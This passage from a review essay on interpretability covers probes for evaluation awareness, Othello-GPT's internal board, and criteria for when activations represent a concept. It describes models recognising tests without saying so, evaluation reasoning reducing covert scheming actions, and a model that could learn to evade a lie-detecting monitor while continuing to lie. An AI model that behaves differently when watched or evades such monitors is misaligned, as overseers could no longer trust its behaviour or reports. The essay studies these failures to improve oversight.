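The SAD prompts are also confounded, because the ones labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions and the ones labelled as deployment are real users' requests. Noël trained a classifier on only the words in each prompt, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" predicted a test, while "write" and "message" predicted deployment. This doesn't show that the probes used those words, but almost any direction related to format or source should separate these prompts to some extent.

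To find out how well a meaningless direction could do, Noël adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. Manek's direction, like the original one, averages the difference between the activations for two answers to each question. Noël kept the questions and activations but chose the sign of each difference at random:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ either +1 or −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two answers to question i. The random signs remove any consistent link with "test" or "deployment". For four Qwen models, these directions still scored on average between 70% and 116% of the values Manek had published. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published score was 0.190 and the random-sign average was 0.203 or 0.220, depending on how Noël laid out the prompt.

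Nguyen and colleagues' random direction had done far worse, barely beating chance, but they tested it only at the layer where their real probe did best. Noël chose the best layer for each random direction and ignored whether its ranking was reversed, as the published score does for the real probe. A control that skips these steps makes the real probe look better than it is.

Chaudhary and colleagues' trend has held up better so far. When Noël subtracted an estimate of how much choosing the best layer contributes, the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. But Noël did not run the random-sign control on Chaudhary and colleagues' models, and the trend is still based on a single set of contrasting prompts.

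Nayan and colleagues report that a probe trained on SAD prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten versions, although the rewriting made one model's answers much worse. They take this as evidence of a representation that doesn't depend on format. But a rewritten question about a hypothetical choice still differs in subject from a request to write a message, and the probe may have used that difference.

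### Several abilities under one name

Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models on six measures that other studies had treated as signs of evaluation awareness. Only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant. Models that were good at telling tests from real conversations were no better on Devbunova's crossed prompts, and probes did not find a clearer signal in them. But they were less affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed (ρ = −0.79), and model size didn't explain this link. A high score on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the others.

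There is still good evidence that models can recognise some tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models about interactions that had ended. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 (2.3% against 11.0%), so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

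Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect this unstated recognition by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in words. The table shows how often the symbol appeared on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, on HarmBench and on real users' prompts from WildChat.

| What the system prompt states | MMLU | HarmBench | WildChat |
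| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about the context | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| This is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| This is deployment | 98.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| This is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

When the prompt included no statement about the context, the symbol's appearance depended mostly on format. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the symbol nearly vanished on the same multiple-choice questions when the prompt included a statement that they weren't a test (bottom row). The model might just be following that statement, although it didn't respond the same way when told it was deployed. Training reinforced the symbol on benchmark questions, which probably explains part of its link with format.

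*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found a similar reliance on format when smaller models classified prompts and explained their reasoning. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models under 5 billion parameters, and about 60% for models of around 12 billion. The larger models more often recalled a particular benchmark or reasoned about the question's purpose. These are the models' stated reasons, which may differ from what determined their answers.

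Steering provides causal evidence. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025), steering the model QwQ in one direction raised the share of responses that showed awareness of a test from 17.7% to 57.9%, and steering it the other way cut the share to 0.8%. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), steering along a probe's direction also made models mention being tested more often. But the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its response. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any of six models, and was mostly no higher than for random directions.

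Donnelly and colleagues found the same mismatch. Steering along a direction built from explicit statements about evaluation raised the rate of the § symbol on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%. But the same direction was near chance at predicting when the symbol would appear on three of four datasets, and the best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.661. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour without reliably predicting when it will occur naturally. However, these probes were built on the original model and may have transferred poorly to the retrained one.

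Recognising a test may also change how a model behaves. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes work by Schoen and colleagues, who found that reasoning about being evaluated can reduce covert actions in tests for scheming, and that removing such reasoning can increase them. On HarmBench, Nayan and colleagues found that telling models a grader would assess the response reduced compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%, but telling them the situation was real reduced it to 12.2%. These results are harder to interpret because both statements may simply have made the models more cautious.

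Even without the format of a test, a model may have reason to suspect one. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's staff working with a coding assistant to separate cues in the task from cues in the environment. Many of the dangerous situations that safety researchers want to study rarely arise in current deployments, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

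## Board positions in a game-playing model: a claim backed by intervention

Anyone can work out an Othello position from the list of moves, whereas it is hard to establish whether a model has recognised a test. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves keeps track of the board. Their evidence is stronger than that for truth or evaluation awareness because they changed the internal representation of the board and checked a precise prediction about what the network would do next.

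### The game and the network

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. All trapped discs then change colour, so a disc's current colour can depend on many earlier moves.

Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5, or that there was a board at all. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 tournament games. On new games, the random-play model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the tournament model's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

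To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers retrained it without the games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, although it had seen none of the test sequences.

### Reading the board

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives each probe's error at its best layer.

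| Probe | Untrained network | Championship model | Random-play model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, while the nonlinear probe did far better. But a nonlinear probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves, a concern that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises about this study. The untrained network partly addresses this concern, because the same kind of probe could not compute the board from its activations. However, training might preserve the moves in a form that a probe can use more easily.

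### Changing the board inside the network

The intervention tests whether the network uses what the probe reads. It has five steps:

1. Give the network part of a game and read its internal board, B, with the nonlinear probe.
2. Choose one disc and change its colour to get a new board, B′.
3. Adjust the activations x in small steps until the probe reports B′. Each step is x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's output p(x) is from B′, and α sets the step size.
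4. Repeat this at each later layer, because the network otherwise tends to restore the original disc using information from earlier layers.
5. Use the rules of Othello to list the N legal moves on B′, and compare them with the network's N most probable moves. Every wrong or missing move counts as an error.

Across 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the edited board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12, or about one error in every eight positions.

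General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce the correct new list of moves. The researchers also chose the edit without using the network's predicted moves. They trained the probe on board positions alone, then adjusted the activations to change the probe's output. This differs importantly from the misleading interventions in GPT-2, where researchers searched for a direction that changed the model's answer.

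Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised these positions and the moves that follow them, so it must be combining smaller pieces of information, such as the states of individual squares. The result doesn't show how small the pieces are. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines running out from its square, and an impossible board can consist entirely of lines that occur in real games. A network that had memorised which moves go with which lines could therefore pass this test too.

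The researchers also edited the squares one at a time to see how much each edit affected the network's top prediction. In the random-play model, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense if that model had learned to predict good moves.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

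Li and colleagues' linear probes failed, so they concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the failure to the labels. They used the same random-play model but labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% when the discs were labelled black or white.

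A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is

c = m · t

Suppose the activations contain m and t separately. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, a·m + b·t + k. The disc is black when m and t are both +1 or both −1, and white otherwise. The probe's outputs for the two black cases add up to 2k, and so do its outputs for the two white cases, so no threshold can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, so it succeeds with either set of labels.

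The linear probe's 75% accuracy also fits this explanation. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 76% of squares (53% + 47%/2).

The failed probe had shown only that one description of the board was not linearly readable. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The same rules apply to both players, so a network that predicts legal moves needs to represent only which discs belong to the player about to move, even though black and white seem the natural categories to someone looking at the board. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

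The new labels also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations instead of adjusting them step by step. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

A more recent control measures how much of a probe's accuracy depends on the flipping of discs. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the moves alone, telling them who had placed a disc on each square and when, but not which discs had since changed colour. They predicted black, white or empty with 80% accuracy. The linear black/white probe was only 74% accurate on the same data, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For the "mine" and "yours" labels, the classifiers scored 81% and the linear probe 99%. The share of the possible improvement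 that the probe achieved is

(probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

which comes to 92%, using unrounded figures. By the same measure, Garg's nonlinear black/white probe achieved 45%, although it had less training data than the original one. This baseline is more demanding than an untrained network because it includes everything about the board that doesn't require flipping discs. Garg notes that a baseline with rough rules for flipping would score higher still.

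### Many local rules

Researchers who examined the network's internals in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the board with many independent rules, each covering a small area. One such rule might be that when a player who holds D4 moves to B4, the opponent's disc on C4 changes hands. A person would apply one general rule about trapped discs to every line on the board. If the network instead learned a separate rule for each place, it could fail wherever it had missed one.

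*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) credits the same researchers with finding a circuit in which a neuron activates after a trapping move and updates the internal board, and describes later work that found neurons for the trapping rule, mostly in layers 5 and 6. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) nevertheless describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to find the legal moves.

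These accounts are compatible. The local rules describe how the network computes the board, and the interventions show that the resulting board affects its moves. A game can last 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay the game one move at a time and probably uses some kind of parallel shortcut. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats square and colour as separate concepts and finds structure shared between the linear probes for different squares, which is some evidence that the squares share a common code.

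Nanda and colleagues found better evidence that the board is only part of the explanation. From about move 30, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, increasingly so towards the end of the game. This was true even when only the squares that made the moves legal had to be correct. The probes also became less accurate late in the game. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the network may rely on simpler cues. But it still uses the board, because editing a disc after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

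### Is the board coherent?

Legal moves can be poor evidence that a model tracks a board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

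They therefore test longer continuations. In the compression test, two different openings lead to the same board, so a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the openings lead to different boards, and the model should recognise continuations that are legal after only one of them. Precision is the share of the model's implied differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it finds. They also replace some of each model's moves with other legal moves chosen at random and check whether the model can still complete a legal game.

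| Test | Championship model | Random-play model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression, precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The random-play model passed easily, which strongly supports Li and colleagues' claim about that model. The championship model failed, even though a nonlinear probe could read the state of a square from it with about 91% accuracy. So a fairly accurate probe is weak evidence that a model will behave as if it tracks the board in unfamiliar games.

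The compression test may be too harsh on the championship model. It counts a move as allowed if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and a single mismatch in 30 sampled continuations is enough to fail a pair of openings. A model of expert play should give many legal but bad moves probabilities near or below that threshold, so small differences in probability could cause failures. The replacement test avoids this problem because it checks only the moves the model rates most probable. Replacing 10% of moves means about six unexpected moves in a full game, and the championship model almost never recovered from that many.

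Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network to predict the labels from 100 examples, repeating this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that generalises by board should make the same prediction for different move orders that lead to the same position, and its predictions for different positions should not be systematically alike. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

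The researchers conclude that the networks don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks. The untrained transformer's scores make this harder to interpret, since it can't have learned the board from Othello. A network that represents each square accurately might also give similar answers to boards that differ by only a few discs, which would lower its second score. In another test, the networks learned to predict which colour had more discs. The transformer trained on Othello was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one, so training on Othello moves had clearly produced something useful for tasks about the board.

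Vafa and colleagues also found that all the networks were more likely to confuse two boards with the same legal moves. When they trained some of the networks to output the whole board, the boards produced often contained errors but still implied the correct legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move. This fits Nanda and colleagues' results for late positions, although the networks Vafa and colleagues tested were different from Othello-GPT.

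Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the original claim in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board's layout without labelled examples. The models also learned similar board features, so the finding is unlikely to be specific to one network. But recovering the layout doesn't show how a model computes the position or whether it will work on unfamiliar games.

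Cao and colleagues asked whether a game-playing model also represents the rules. The random-play model rarely predicted illegal moves, although their probability rose to 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes on the activations could also classify whether a move in the input was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. This is weaker evidence than the board interventions. The training data contained no illegal moves, so the probes may be detecting that a move is unexpected, much as a truth probe might detect improbable text. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

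### Why the same test is harder for honesty

The rules of Othello determine the state of all 64 squares after every move, so researchers can label millions of positions without relying on judgement. Labels for honesty, by contrast, depend on what a model believes, which researchers can only infer.

Counterfactuals are also easy to construct in Othello. A program can change the disc on one square and leave the other 63 squares alone, even if no legal game could produce the resulting board. Researchers can also change the rules, as in *MetaOthello* (2026), a family of games with different starting boards, legal moves and effects of a move on the board. It is much harder to change a model's intention to deceive without also changing the instruction it is following, the role it is playing or the wording of its reply.

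The game's most important advantage is that its rules determine exactly which moves are legal on an edited board. No rules determine what a model will say once it has become more honest, because it might admit a lie, refuse to answer or express doubt. A steering experiment that produces more truthful answers therefore tests a much vaguer prediction, and a change in caution or obedience could produce the same result.

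Tests of narrower beliefs can come closer to the Othello standard. For example, French grammar determines which word endings the models trained to hide a belief that the user was a woman should use if they hold that belief. Researchers could edit the belief in the activations and check whether the endings change while unrelated parts of the translation stay the same. That would be good evidence that the model uses the belief, but researchers would still need a separate test of whether the model was lying about it.

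## When a correlate counts as part of the concept: criteria for representation

Editing a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board changes its moves, which is strong evidence that the network uses that board. Whether the network represents the actual board depends on what we require of a representation. These requirements matter most for concepts such as honesty, which are hard to separate from their usual correlates.

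### Decoding the brain

Neuroscientists decoded brain activity years before anyone probed a language model. In a typical experiment, people look at tilted stripes while a scanner records activity in many small blocks of the brain. Researchers then train a linear classifier to predict the stripes' tilt from the recordings. Many researchers infer that if a classifier can decode information from a pattern of brain activity, the pattern probably represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false.

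The argument for the dictum is that one brain area must pass information to the next in a form that neurons can use. A neuron roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear classifier does, so the brain should be able to use any information the classifier can decode. The same reasoning makes linear probes attractive for language models. Ritchie and colleagues reply that even linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning they exploit any difference that helps them classify, whether or not the brain uses it.

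Studies of brain areas that scientists already understand well show that decoding accuracy can be a poor guide to what an area represents. Classifiers have decoded the direction of motion more accurately from the primary visual cortex than from an area specialised for motion (86% against 65% in one study). Conversely, recordings from single neurons in monkeys show that some areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but classifiers could not decode this from brain scans. Decoding can also succeed when the code differs from the one researchers have in mind. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which researchers decoded binary representations of numbers using features of their decimal form.

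Ritchie and colleagues think decoding becomes better evidence of representation when the structure of the activity predicts behaviour in a psychologically plausible way. For example, people should recognise an object faster when their brain activity lies further from the classifier's boundary, and two studies found this. In a similar check of Heidari and colleagues' probes for evaluation awareness, a prompt's score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

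### Information, use and error

Researchers can do more with an artificial network than with a brain, because they can read and change every activation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses this access to test three criteria for saying that activations represent a property:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
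3. Misrepresentation: the activations can get the property wrong.

The third criterion, which separates representation from mere correlation, is that a representation can be wrong. When it is, the mistake should help explain the network's errors. Smoke, an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it.

A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. To test for use, researchers change the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties keep giving about the same answers. If the network then does its task worse, it was using the information. To test for misrepresentation, researchers push the activations towards the correct value and check whether the network's output improves. For example, if BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical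 because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, changing only that representation to "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Othello-GPT comes close to meeting all three criteria. The linear probes show that its activations carry information about the board, and the disc-editing experiments show that the network uses that information. Since an edited board contradicts the actual list of moves, the editing experiments also show that the internal board can be wrong while the network still relies on it. Harding's own test would use mistakes the network makes without intervention. Researchers would find an illegal prediction where the probe's output is also wrong about a disc, correct that disc in the internal board, and check whether the prediction becomes legal. The championship model would suit this test better than the random-play model, which hardly ever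 makes an illegal move.

Without the requirement to leave other properties alone, the classifier that sorts people by their glasses would count as representing class A, because it passes the tests for information and use and misclassifies people in class B who wear glasses. It fails Harding's test because nobody can change its signal for class A without also changing its signal for glasses, but researchers will detect this failure only if they think to check for glasses.

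*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. For example, a network with a correct internal board will still play illegal moves if it applies the rules badly. Dropping the criterion makes little difference to the problem of confounds, because a signal for glasses can incorrectly indicate class A, just as a real representation of class A can.

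### Four criteria for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose criteria for a narrower case, an internal state that plays the role of belief. A state can meet these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. Their tests of truth probes on negated sentences shaped the criteria.

Accuracy means the state should mostly match the truth on questions the model should be able to answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. However, researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where the truth is also what most people believe.

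Coherence means the readings should fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup", and a statement's negation should get the opposite one. Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but coherent readings shouldn't mark both statements as false. Coherence is a weak test on its own because many other properties also satisfy it, as Farquhar and colleagues showed for CCS.

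Uniformity means the same method should read the model's beliefs about cities, numbers and everything else. This is partly a practical requirement, since a belief detector is most useful on questions where nobody knows the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth.

Use means that the state should affect the model's output as a belief would. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should stop recommending an umbrella when asked what to take out in the rain. This is hard to test in general because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave very differently.

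The truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found only partly meets these criteria. It is accurate on simple facts, but it is coherent only if its training data includes negated statements, and the evidence on uniformity is mixed. The evidence that the model uses it is weak, because a direction learned from likely and unlikely text has much of the same effect on the model's verdicts.

Even a state that met all four criteria on the usual datasets might track what people commonly believe rather than what is true. Information about common beliefs helps a model predict human writing on every subject, and those beliefs are fairly accurate and coherent. To separate the two, researchers need statements that are widely but wrongly believed or disbelieved.

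### Measuring what else a score contains

Psychologists have long required that a test of one trait should not depend on a second trait when the first is held fixed, even if the two are correlated. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, applies this standard to probes. Let T be the trait the probe should detect and N a "nuisance" that often accompanies it, each either 0 or 1. Compare two scores:

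s₁ = T, s₂ = T + 0.8N

Under s₂, every case with the trait scores at least 1 and every case without it scores at most 0.8. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, but s₂ changes by 0.8 when only the nuisance changes.

Klein trained many linear probes on the activations of two language models, using texts in which the nuisance matched the trait 90% of the time. Next came edits to the test texts that were meant to change only the nuisance. The measure of interest is

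sensitivity = average change in score / average gap in score between texts with and without the trait

so a sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the trait would. The table gives results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The sensitivities are for probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, and the last column covers all probes with an AUROC within 0.01 of the best.

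| Trait | Nuisance | Best AUROC | Sensitivity to nuisance | AUROC with correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.44–0.69 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.83–0.97 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Negative product review | First-person words | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.85–0.95 |

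Rewriting only what a review said about the food moved one "service" probe's score 83% of the way to the opposite verdict on the service. Choosing the most accurate probe did not reliably prevent this, because more accurate probes were less sensitive to such changes in some settings and more sensitive in others. The probes also relied on first-person words when the training texts linked them to sentiment, although the two are almost unrelated in ordinary reviews.

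Removing the correlation from the training texts eliminated most of the systematic effect. When researchers can't do that, they can remove the nuisance's direction from the activations before fitting a probe, then select the probe that does best on texts where the trait and the nuisance conflict. For Qwen, this reduced the average sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy.

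Language models used to check the accepted negation edits flagged 12% to 22% of them for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for breaking the text. The results also concern only what a score tracks in a text, so a probe could pass Klein's test and still fail Harding's test for use.

A broader check is to try each probe on every other concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does this and finds that its probes do well on their own concepts but no better than chance on unrelated ones.

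### Tracing how a model computes the signal

Both kinds of check require a list of suspected confounds. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, instead trace a probe's score back through the model to see what produces it. They replace part of the network's computation with features like those of a sparse autoencoder, then follow the features that contribute to the score on each prompt.

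This can reveal cues that nobody suspected. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature contributed to the "reasoning" probe on 71 prompts that required reasoning and on none that required only recall. It responds to either/or wording such as "formal or casual", so the probe was partly detecting how the questions were phrased. The "truthfulness" probe relied partly on features for place names and on a feature for personal names and academic institutions. Palit and colleagues describe that last feature as specific to the dataset.

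They also removed the features that contributed to a probe's score but not to the model's choice of next word. The toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. For truthfulness, the score fell from 41.9 to 29.8, and the word changed in 25% of cases. Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate mechanisms to detect concepts and choose words. But they had picked these features because, according to the tracing, they played no role in choosing the word, so the result mainly confirms that the tracing works. When they removed features that contributed to both, the word changed in 38% of cases for toxicity and 67% for truthfulness.

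### What counts as a confound depends on the claim

Calling grooming a confound assumes that it isn't part of sexual orientation. A critic could object that people express their orientation partly through how they present themselves, so a classifier that detects grooming has detected something real about orientation. Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the classifier is used to show. Grooming is a confound for Wang and Kosinski's claim about anatomy, but not for their warning about privacy, which holds whichever cue the classifier uses.

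Researchers can't determine by testing which definition of a concept to use, but they can test what follows from the one they choose. If sexual orientation means whom a man is attracted to, shaving off his beard shouldn't change the classifier's score for him, but if it includes how he presents himself, the score may change.

Honesty and compliance are harder to separate because developers usually want assistants to be honest, so the honest reply is normally also the obedient one. They still differ in meaning, and von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe that tracked truth rather than obedience where the two conflicted.

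To show that the model has separate internal states for honesty and obedience, researchers would have to change one in the activations without changing the other. Harding suggests that if two properties are correlated in the training data and no intervention can change one alone, there may be no fact about which of them the network represents. In that case, no experiment could establish that the model represents honesty.

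### The list of confounds has no end

Researchers can control only for confounds they have thought of. Harding accepts this, but points out that training probes for more properties takes little effort, and that keeping changes to the activations small limits unforeseen side effects. Klein likewise treats passing such tests as necessary but not sufficient. For example, on Gemma 4 the follow-up lie detector passed three tests for specific confounds and then failed on the persona replies.

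But if a claim needed a complete list of confounds, no claim about a classifier could ever have support. A more reasonable standard is whether the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Bayes's rule makes this precise:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass if the claim is true) / P(pass if it is false)

Held-out data from the same source usually share the confound, so a model that relies on the confound is about as likely to pass the test as one that represents the concept. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents the concept, however large the test set. In the Othello experiments, a network that ignored its internal board would have had almost no chance of predicting the right moves after 1,000 different edits to that board, so the correct predictions are strong evidence that the network used it.

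Some tests, such as those with laboratory portraits or X-rays from a new hospital, also rule out confounds that nobody has listed. They can't rule out a confound that is present in all the test conditions, but they leave far fewer candidates.

### A monitor that only has to work

Some engineers decode brain activity so that a person can move a cursor or a prosthetic limb. Ritchie and colleagues note that these engineers are little concerned with whether their decoder works as the brain does, and don't draw conclusions about what the brain represents. A company that wants to catch lies could take the same attitude. As long as its detector flags the right replies, the company might not care whether it responds to lying or to something correlated with lying.

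While conditions stay the same, it doesn't matter whether a classifier uses the concept or its correlates, and relying on correlates can even help. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared ordinary probes for everyday objects with probes trained to respond to the part of the image containing the object. The ordinary probes were 83% accurate and the others 63%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with random images, the ordinary probes fell to 55%, close to chance, while the others fell only to 59%. Neither kind worked well on the altered images, but only the ordinary probes had seemed reliable on the originals.

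Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore propose reporting three measures besides ordinary accuracy: accuracy with random backgrounds, the share of the positive evidence that comes from the object, and how little the score changes after flipping the image or adding noise. Klein's restaurant probes show the same danger in text. Probes with an AUROC of about 0.96 scored between 0.44 and 0.69 on reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse.

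Someone using a prosthetic arm notices at once when it moves the wrong way, and engineers can adjust the decoder, but when a lie detector misses a lie, there may be no visible sign of the error. The conditions the detector works in are also likely to change, because developers release new models and users write new kinds of prompt. If developers penalise a model for replies that the detector flags, the model may stop showing the correlate and keep lying. A company needs evidence about which cues its monitor uses unless it has another way to find out, soon enough, that the monitor has stopped working.
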